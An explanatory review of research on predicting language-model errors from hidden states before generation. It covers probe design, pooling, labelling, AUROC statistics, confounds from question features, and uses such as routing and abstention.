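# Predicting language-model errors from hidden states before the answer: layer, pooling, length and norm

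## What it means to read a model's state before it answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it writes an answer, it processes the whole prompt and computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each prompt token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on these hidden states while keeping the model fixed. Such a probe can often predict whether the coming answer will be wrong. A pre-generation probe uses only the hidden states computed before the model writes its first answer token.

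The practical appeal of an early warning is that the system can avoid generating an answer that nobody will use. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, note that it could instead abstain, retrieve documents first, or route the question to another model. The method needs access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, often small ones. Much of that evidence is in preprints.

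### From a question to a hidden state

Meta's *Llama 3.1* prompt guide uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" A tokenizer splits it into perhaps seven tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector for each. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probes Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in which each vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 36 layers.

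Each layer does two things. Its attention part brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, and its feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream, the picture around which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their account of the architecture. For one token, with h(ℓ) as the hidden state after layer ℓ and h(0) as the starting vector:

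h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "France" can hold information about "capital" but not about the question mark that follows. This matters for probing because only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes.

It is also the position from which the model predicts. After the final layer L, the model normalizes the last position's state (LN below) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

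p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

Ideally, "Paris" gets most of the probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Everything before that choice depends only on the prompt, so two runs of the same prompt produce the same hidden states, apart from rounding differences, even if the sampled answers differ. A pre-generation probe can therefore at best estimate how likely an error is, and can't tell which of the sampled answers will be wrong.

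A model's next-token prediction forms gradually across its layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a translation map for each layer of eight open models to read a provisional next-token prediction from intermediate states. The model's final top token already ranked first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, and at about 35% roughly a fifth of the way through the layers. Only in about the last fifth of the layers was that token represented in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode directly. Their data were general text rather than questions with right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether what the model writes next will be true.

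### The last prompt token

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, in which a template wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking. In Llama 3.1, the question comes between a header that names the user and an end-of-turn marker. Another header then names the assistant, and in the format as Meta prints it, the marker that closes this header is the last prompt token. This token is not part of the question, but its hidden state can include information from every word of the question through attention, which is why so many probes read it.

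Templates differ even between models built on the same base model. Zephyr-7B's template ends with a marker for the assistant's turn, while Mistral-7B-Instruct's ends with the marker that closes the user's message. Hugging Face also names Llama as a family with no special tokens before the response, which contradicts Meta's own format for Llama 3.1. Two studies that both report using "the last token" may therefore have used tokens with different functions. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token of the query, which is not necessarily the last token of the prompt.

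### One vector from many

A prompt of n tokens gives n hidden states at each layer, but a probe takes one vector. Pooling is the rule for reducing the n states to that vector. The table applies the four basic rules to a toy prompt of three tokens with two-dimensional states (1, 5), (3, 0) and (2, −2).

| Pooling rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | hₙ | (2, −2) |
| Mean | (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n | (2, 1) |
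| Sum | h₁ + … + hₙ | (6, 3) |
| Max | the largest value in each dimension, taken separately | (3, 5) |

The max vector is not the state of any single token in the prompt, since its entries come from different tokens. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so it tends to grow with prompt length. Attention pooling extends the mean by learning a weight for each token.

Growth of this kind shows up in the activation norm, the length of a hidden-state vector x with d entries:

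‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

In the toy example, the mean and the sum point in the same direction and differ only in norm, which is √5 (about 2.2) for the mean and √45 (about 6.7) for the sum. In real models, a few tokens, typically the first, can have extremely large entries (massive activations) that outweigh the rest. The normalization step before the unembedding matrix removes most differences in norm, but they remain in the input to a probe on the raw state.

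### The probe and its training

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the pooled vector h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

risk = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With h = (2, 1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, the total is 0.2 and the risk is 0.55.

Training starts from prompts whose outcomes the researcher already knows. Let y be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let p be the probe's risk. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

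loss = −[y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

If the answer in the toy case is wrong, a risk of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60, and a risk of 0.9 would give 0.11. An optimizer adjusts w and b to lower the average loss over the training prompts.

Di Cicco had only 444 coding tasks, and each hidden state had 2,560 dimensions. A linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can generally fit any set of training labels, even random ones, so only its score on held-out tasks is meaningful. To limit overfitting, he rescales every dimension to zero mean and unit variance, keeps only the principal components that cover 95% of the variance, and then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

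Ji and colleagues trained a small neural network on the query's state rather than a linear probe, which affects how to interpret a good score. A successful linear probe shows that one direction in the state separates errors from correct answers, while a more flexible classifier may compute part of that separation itself.

### What counts as an error

The simplest label comes from one greedy answer, which a rule marks right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev object that this can misstate the risk badly. Suppose a model's most probable answer is correct and has probability 0.3, while a scatter of wrong answers shares the other 0.7. Greedy decoding gives the label "correct", yet a user who samples from the model gets a wrong answer seven times in ten. Their alternative is to sample N answers and use the fraction that are wrong:

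soft label = (number of wrong answers) / N

They drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The same cross-entropy loss works with these fractional labels, and for a label of 0.7 it is lowest when the probe's risk is exactly 0.7. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate. If the true risk is 0.7, the label has a standard error of about 0.14. Changing only the labels still improved their pre-generation attention probes for all five models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, probe performance did not change for two of the five models.

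Either way, someone has to decide what "wrong" means, and the rules vary a lot.

- Di Cicco ran unit tests on the generated code. Of 444 first attempts, 266 failed. He capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be programs that ran out of room.
- Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept any response that contains the reference answer, or one that passes thresholds for both word overlap and similarity of meaning.
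- Ji and colleagues combine three automatic measures and label a response only when all three agree that it is good or that it is bad. Their rule gives the mixed cases no label, which probably makes the two classes easier to tell apart.

Much of this literature calls its target "hallucination", a term that blurs the differences between errors, fabrications and refusals. For the question about France, "Lyon" is an error. "Paris, which became the capital by a treaty of 1312" contains a fabrication, an invented claim stated as fact, but a rule that only looks for "Paris" marks it correct. The same rule would normally mark "I don't know" wrong, although it is a refusal and invents nothing. A probe trained on such labels might therefore learn in part to predict refusals. "Error", meaning an answer that the study's own rule marks wrong, fits the data better because it doesn't imply that the model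 invented anything.

### Scoring the probe

The standard metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means random ranking, and values below 0.5 mean that correct answers tend to get higher risk scores than errors.

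Suppose a probe assigns risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three errors, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three correct answers. There are nine pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, and the errors at 0.6 and 0.4 outrank two each. The error therefore ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk would not change it, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still give risks that are far too high or too low.

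Is 0.78 good? With six answers, nobody can say. If the scores carried no information, all 20 ways of placing three errors among six ranks would be equally likely, and four of them do at least this well. For larger samples Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, give the variance in the no-signal case, from which the standard error follows. With n1 errors and n0 correct answers it is:

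SE = √((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 · n1 · n0))

For 100 errors and 100 correct answers, the standard error is about 0.041. A probe with no predictive power would score between 0.42 and 0.58 on about 95% of tests of this size, so a reported 0.56 is weak evidence that a probe can predict errors. With n answers in each group, *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning* simplifies the variance to roughly 1/(6n), so halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

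Published intervals can understate how much a result would vary on new tasks. Di Cicco reports 0.881 ± 0.008 for his pre-generation probe, averaged over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. That interval describes only how stable the average is across splits. For a new set of tasks, the formula that Dowding and Haufe give for a probe with real signal suggests about ± 0.03 at this sample size. The result is still far above chance, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between probes on such data deserve little weight.

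A high AUROC can also result from a confound, a property related to both the hidden state and the error label. Prompt length is the most obvious example. If longer coding tasks are harder and longer prompts produce recognizably different states, a probe could predict failure by measuring length without detecting whether the model can solve the task. In Di Cicco's data, the number of prompt tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.657. One way to check how much predictive signal remains is residualization, which subtracts from each hidden-state dimension the part that length predicts.

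The time of reading also matters, because "before the answer" can mean before the model generates any text, or after it starts reasoning but before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 from states that include the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where no answer had yet appeared. A classifier given only the text of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. A strict pre-generation probe has no reasoning tokens to use. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of language models on local devices, puts the boundary at decoding, before which the state reflects only the question and after which it also reflects the generated answer.

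A good pre-generation score has three possible interpretations. The first is that, by the end of the prompt, the model's state already contains information about whether this model will answer correctly. The second is that the probe detects the question's difficulty, topic or form, and captures little about what the model knows. The third is that most of the signal appears only as the model writes its answer, so a probe on the prompt can recover only part of it.

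## The view that the model's state already signals a coming error

For a short factual answer, a model does much of the lookup while it reads the prompt, so a lookup that finds nothing could leave a trace before the model writes a word. When the prompt is "When was LeBron James born?", early attention heads (the units inside a layer that move information between tokens) gather the pieces of the name into the hidden state of its last token. Later heads extract attributes such as the birth year from that state and carry them to the final position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this circuit in two Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*, and earlier work had described it in other models.

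### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for that trace with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Then they scored every direction at the last token of the name:

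separation = (share of known names where the direction is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

Reversing the subtraction finds directions for unknown names. Some directions separate known from unknown names for all four types of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one direction is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two directions separate the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men".

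To test whether these directions affect behavior, they added a multiple of one direction to the chat model's hidden states while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly. With the known-name direction added, the model also made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name direction also suppressed the attention heads that extract facts from the name.

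The added vectors had about twice the norm of the hidden state, so steering alone doesn't show that the direction controls refusals at its ordinary strength. A second test gives stronger evidence. Editing the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

A model may recognize a name and still fail to answer a question about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, measured how well a probe can predict a model's accuracy from the name alone. Their method, KEEN, gives the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and reads the state at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. A linear probe with a sigmoid predicts the share of questions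 about that subject the model will answer correctly. For George Washington, Pythia 12B got 67% of 12 questions right, so the probe's target is 0.67.

The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and the test used subjects that the probe had not seen. Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68, so the probe accounts for about 34% to 46% of the variation between subjects (the square of the correlation). Separate probes predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

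Fame is the obvious alternative explanation, because models tend to answer more accurately about famous people. Wikipedia page views correlated with question accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. However, Gottesman and Geva add in a footnote that a thresholded logarithm of page views reached 0.65 for Vicuna 13B's biographies. KEEN, which uses the hidden state, reached 0.66 there, little better than page views.

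Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that KEEN measures the model's knowledge. They trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects. The KEEN scores of those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The subjects' names and fame stayed the same, so the scores changed because the model did.

### From "I know" to hallucination risk

The idea of predicting a model's success from the question predates this account of the mechanism. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added an output head that can produce this estimate at any token position, including before the model answers.

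Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Together the copies act as a label of two thirds, like the soft labels Miftakhova and Zaytsev later used. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage. They hoped this would carry over better to new kinds of questions, but did not see the large benefits they expected.

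In 2024, Ji and colleagues extended the approach from question answering to 15 task types, including translation and summarization, with data from over 700 datasets. They read Llama2-7B's state at the last token of the query, before the model generated a response, and used it to predict their hallucination label for the response with an average accuracy of 84.32%. Accuracy was 74.22% for dialogue, 76.90% for translation and 96.00% for number conversion. Asking the model whether it could answer was much less useful, because its reply was nearly always yes.

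They also tested the lookup idea more directly, using BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama2 had probably seen in training, and from 2024, which it could not have seen. Their classifier distinguished the two sets with 80.24% accuracy. They matched the sets for length and general meaning, but the people and events named in a headline can still reveal its year.

Two of their checks limit what we can conclude from the 84% accuracy. When they trained on question answering and tested on translation, accuracy fell to 65.10%, and in the other direction it fell to 37.50%. They also predicted Llama2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B, which lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points on the four tasks they tried. Mistral's states hold no record of what Llama2 in particular learned, so most of the accuracy on those tasks must come from something the two models share,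 such as similar training data or the same reaction to a hard question.

In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) examined how early in the question the signal appears. Their classifier, a small neural network, uses only states from the question, with mean, max or last-token pooling. They removed the states of the final one, two or three question tokens. Tokens attend only backwards, so this has the same effect as stopping the model before it processes the last words. For comparison, they trained a classifier that also uses the states of the generated answer. The table gives some of their accuracies on NQ-open, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia.

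| Model | Question and answer | Whole question | Without last token | Without last 2 | Without last 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.8% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.2% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 70.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 81.0% | 77.1% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 65.9% |

Part of the signal is present before the question is complete, as the lookup account predicts for questions that name their subject early. But a classifier that reacts to the topic would show the same pattern. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of predicting Llama3-8B-Instruct's errors was 74.3% with the whole question and with one, two or three tokens removed. These problems have no famous subject to look up, so a failed lookup can't explain the score.

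The 50% chance baseline that Alnuhait and colleagues used is also probably too low. They balanced right and wrong answers in the training data, but they used the same test set for every model, and it probably isn't balanced for each of them. If 70% of a model's test answers are wrong, a classifier that always predicts "wrong" scores 70%.

They also tried to rule out that the classifier merely recognizes hard questions. When they trained it on the vectors that enter Llama-2-7B's first layer, which represent each word separately, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 72.9% to 52.3%. They conclude that question difficulty plays no part. That conclusion is too strong, because difficulty often depends on how the words combine, which these vectors don't capture. The test does rule out a classifier that relies on single words.

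### One direction for factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran the cleanest test of the view for factual questions. They wanted to know whether the results of Kadavath and colleagues, which came from proprietary models and without published code, would hold in open ones. They also chose about the simplest probe possible. At one layer, they averaged the states of questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and of questions that it got wrong (μ₀). The difference between the averages is the direction w, and a new state h gets its score from its position along w:

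w = μ₁ − μ₀

score = (h − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) · w / ‖w‖

A high score predicts a correct answer. The score is computed from the model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before generation. The experiments tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each answering at temperature 0. The prompt included three worked examples to set the answer format.

They chose the layer using 10,000 held-out questions, then learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions. They tested the same direction on five other datasets: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", Olympic gold medals, and GSM8K. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the same TriviaQA results, using embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier uses no information from inside the model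 that answers the question. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the hidden-state direction, followed by that of the text classifier.

| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
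| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

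On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier outperformed the hidden-state direction for five of the six models. A second version, based on boosted decision trees, reached 0.83 to 0.90 and outperformed it for all six. So on familiar kinds of questions, a classifier using only the text could predict errors at least as well as this probe.

The hidden-state direction transfers better than the text classifiers to new kinds of questions. On questions about people and cities, it scores higher for every model, by 0.06 to 0.22 AUROC, and on arithmetic the text classifier is near or below chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a transferable signal about the model's own competence. That is the natural reading, but the comparison changes both the input and the type of classifier. The text classifiers are more flexible than a difference of two averages, so they can more easily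 pick up patterns specific to TriviaQA. The decision trees, which are more flexible still, mostly transferred worse than the logistic regression. A difference-of-averages probe on the text embeddings would have separated the effect of the input from that of the classifier.

They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. Stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor, with AUROCs often close to 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.91 for stated confidence and 0.84 for the direction.

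The trivia direction fails on GSM8K, scoring 0.50 to 0.60. More training data from TriviaQA didn't help, although 160 questions were enough for robust performance on the other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may occupy different directions. But the trivia direction works well on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle. A more likely explanation is that simple sums resemble recall, because the model can retrieve the answer to "5 plus 2", whereas a word problem requires several steps.

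The individual scores also fit an account based on recall. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores include the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Wrong answers with high scores were often off by only one or a few years. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores, partly because the researchers counted those replies as wrong when they computed the direction.

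The signal may also vary more across datasets than a single direction suggests. Most of the directions computed separately from the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to one another. If they all captured the same internal estimate of success, they should have been similar. Some probably reflect features of their dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers.

### Mathematics and code

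Probes predict errors on mathematics much better when they are trained on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on math and coding problems, using the hidden state at one of the last chat-template tokens, before generation. They chose the layer, token and regularization strength on validation data and scored the test set once. Most of their labels came from majority voting, in which the model answers five times and its most common answer is graded.

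On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an AUROC of 0.85. A classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) reached 0.76, and one using only question length reached 0.68. Probes trained on MATH also reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K in six of seven model settings. The comparison with *No Answer Needed* is loose because the models and probes differ, but it suggests that word problems have their own signal, which a direction learned from trivia questions misses.

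On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91 at predicting whether at least one of five programs would work. Predictions from word frequencies were more competitive here. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they scored 0.83, slightly above the probe's 0.81.

Lugoloobi and colleagues then found that linear probes on hidden states predict how hard people find a problem better than how often the model solves it. On a set of American school competition problems (AMC), the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty ratings based on students' results, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Part of the gap is probably noise, since each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five attempts. Still, the probe for model success predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail better than the human ratings did.

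The signal weakens as models reason for longer, which casts doubt on this view. When GPT-OSS-20B went from the lowest of its three reasoning-effort settings to the highest, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

The average hides very different results, though. It combines MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems.

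| Reasoning effort | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.375 | 0.64 |

On MATH there is no decline. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked two failures. With so few failures, the standard error for a probe with no signal is about 0.21, which makes the 0.375 uninformative. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network recovers part of the loss, averaging 0.76 at high effort. But the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, so that recovery depends on the same two failures.

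A decline remains on larger samples. On the AMC problems, with 2,975 test questions, the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691. On MATH, it was 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A long chain of reasoning could plausibly weaken a prediction made beforehand, since it gives the model more chances to make mistakes and to correct them.

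### What an early warning permits

A system that gets a warning before generation has several options.

- It can abstain, which suits questions where a wrong answer does more harm than none.
- It can retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, which helps most when the model lacks a fact. Both Ji and colleagues and Gottesman and Geva propose this use.
- It can send the question to a stronger model, or let the same model reason for longer.
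- It can try to change the hidden state itself. Alnuhait and colleagues trained a second network to do so, and GPT-4o as judge preferred the altered model's answers more often than the originals.

The check takes little compute in each case. Ji and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per query for their classifier, against 3.37 seconds to generate a response of up to 50 tokens.

Routing is the use with the most detailed test. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Each question goes to the option i with the highest value of

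pᵢ − λ · cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probe's estimate of success, cᵢ the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ the weight that the operator gives to cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.05, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. The values are 0.79 and 0.75, so the cheap model gets the question.

The table compares the router with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, with a cheaper single option, and with an oracle given advance information on which models will succeed. The router's costs include reading every question with all the candidates.

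| Benchmark | High effort for everything | Router | Cheaper option for everything | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0% for $40.00 | 92.1% for $12.56 | 91.4% for $11.78 (medium effort) | 95.7% for $6.44 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3% for $1.74 | 93.3% for $1.13 | 83.3% for $0.49 (medium effort) | 93.3% for $0.55 |
| GSM8K | 94.4% for $2.14 | 94.5% for $0.47 | 94.5% for $0.43 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 97.8% for $0.42 |

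The main result is a saving of about 70% on MATH at the accuracy of the best single option, high effort. But medium effort costs slightly less than the router and is only 0.7 percentage points less accurate. High effort is poor value on this benchmark, and an operator could save most of the money by using medium effort, without any probe.

Routing did not help on GSM8K, where the small math model was already as accurate as the expensive options. It also did badly on AIME at low budgets. The router solved 83.3% of the problems for $0.54, while medium effort alone solved as many for $0.49 and the oracle solved 93.3% for about the same price. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute such gaps to unreliable probes rather than to the routing rule. Routing helps when the models differ in which questions they can solve and the probes can tell those questions apart, which they could not do on AIME.

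### How often an alarm is right

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a probe catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If 200 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 120 wrong answers and 80 correct ones. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 30 wrong answers and 95 correct ones.

| | 20% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
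| Errors flagged | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 120 / 200 = 60% | 30 / 125 = 24% |

The probe is equally good in both columns, and its AUROC would be the same. With e as the share of wrong answers, r as the share of errors caught and f as the share of correct answers flagged, the general rule is:

share of alarms that are right = r · e / (r · e + f · (1 − e))

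These rates are also fairly optimistic. If the risk scores of errors and of correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, near the top of what these studies found. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch only about 30% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If 5% of answers were wrong, about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

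Whether 24% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If it triggers a document search, 95 unnecessary searches per 1,000 questions may be acceptable in exchange for help with 30 answers that would have been wrong. If it makes the system abstain, users lose 95 correct answers along with the 30 wrong ones. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 5% to 2.3%, but abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 4.2 times (125 / 30) as much harm as a missing one. At an error rate of 20%, the system withholds 200 answers to avoid 120 wrong ones, so the threshold drops to about 1.7 times. The same probe therefore becomes harder to use for abstention as the model improves and makes fewer errors.

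The 10% false-alarm rate also holds only for the kind of question used to set the threshold. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set a threshold for Ministral 8B on TriviaQA and applied it to the questions about cities. The ranking carried over well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the yes-or-no decisions had an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.77 for a direction and threshold learned from city questions. An operator who moves a probe to a new kind of question therefore needs some labeled answers of that kind to reset the threshold.

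## The view that the probe reads the question rather than the model's knowledge

Someone who knows that a model is weak on history and strong on science can predict many of its errors from the questions alone, and a probe could work the same way. The hidden state at the end of a prompt has to carry the topic and form of the question, because the model needs both to answer. Training the probe gives weight to any feature that correlates with the error labels. If history questions fail more often, a direction that separates history from science will score well, even if the state contains nothing about whether the model knows the particular fact. *No Answer Needed* shows how well question features can predict errors, since its text classifiers mostly beat the hidden-state direction on TriviaQA.

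### A score of 0.80 from the dataset alone

Suppose we pool two datasets of 100 questions each, and the model gets 80 wrong in dataset A and 20 in dataset B. A probe that can only tell the two datasets apart gives every A question a risk of 0.8 and every B question a risk of 0.2. We compute its AUROC by pairing each of the 100 errors with each of the 100 correct answers.

| Error from | Correct answer from | Share of pairs | Outcome |
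|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | error ranks higher |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | tie |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | tie |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | error ranks lower |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either dataset every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. Comparing the predicted risks with the actual error rates wouldn't reveal the problem, since 80% of the answers with a risk of 0.8 are wrong.

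For two equally large groups with error rates a and b, the general result is:

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / (2 · (a + b) · (2 − a − b))

The groups can also be question types within a single dataset. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) report that LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset, but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. In an equal mixture of the two, a probe that recognizes only the type of question would score 0.67.

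### How much a small text encoder can predict

Some shortcuts come from faulty labels. Seo and colleagues give the example "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?", for which the dataset ParaRel accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to questions of this form tend to be marked wrong. Nobody can list every such shortcut, so Seo and colleagues devised a four-step measure that doesn't need a list, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

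1. Ask LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network to predict those marks from the model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins, before the model generates it.
3. Run the same questions through sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is probably too small to hold much factual knowledge. Train a second network of the same design to predict LLaMA's marks from sBERT's vectors. Its score is the AQE.
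4. Subtract: model-side contribution = score from LLaMA's states − AQE.

The AQE, which uses no information from inside LLaMA, was between 0.67 and 0.83 AUROC on all six datasets. Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use by removing question types that are easy to guess, or by testing on subject areas absent from the training data.

| Dataset | LLaMA's states | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
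| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new subject areas | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
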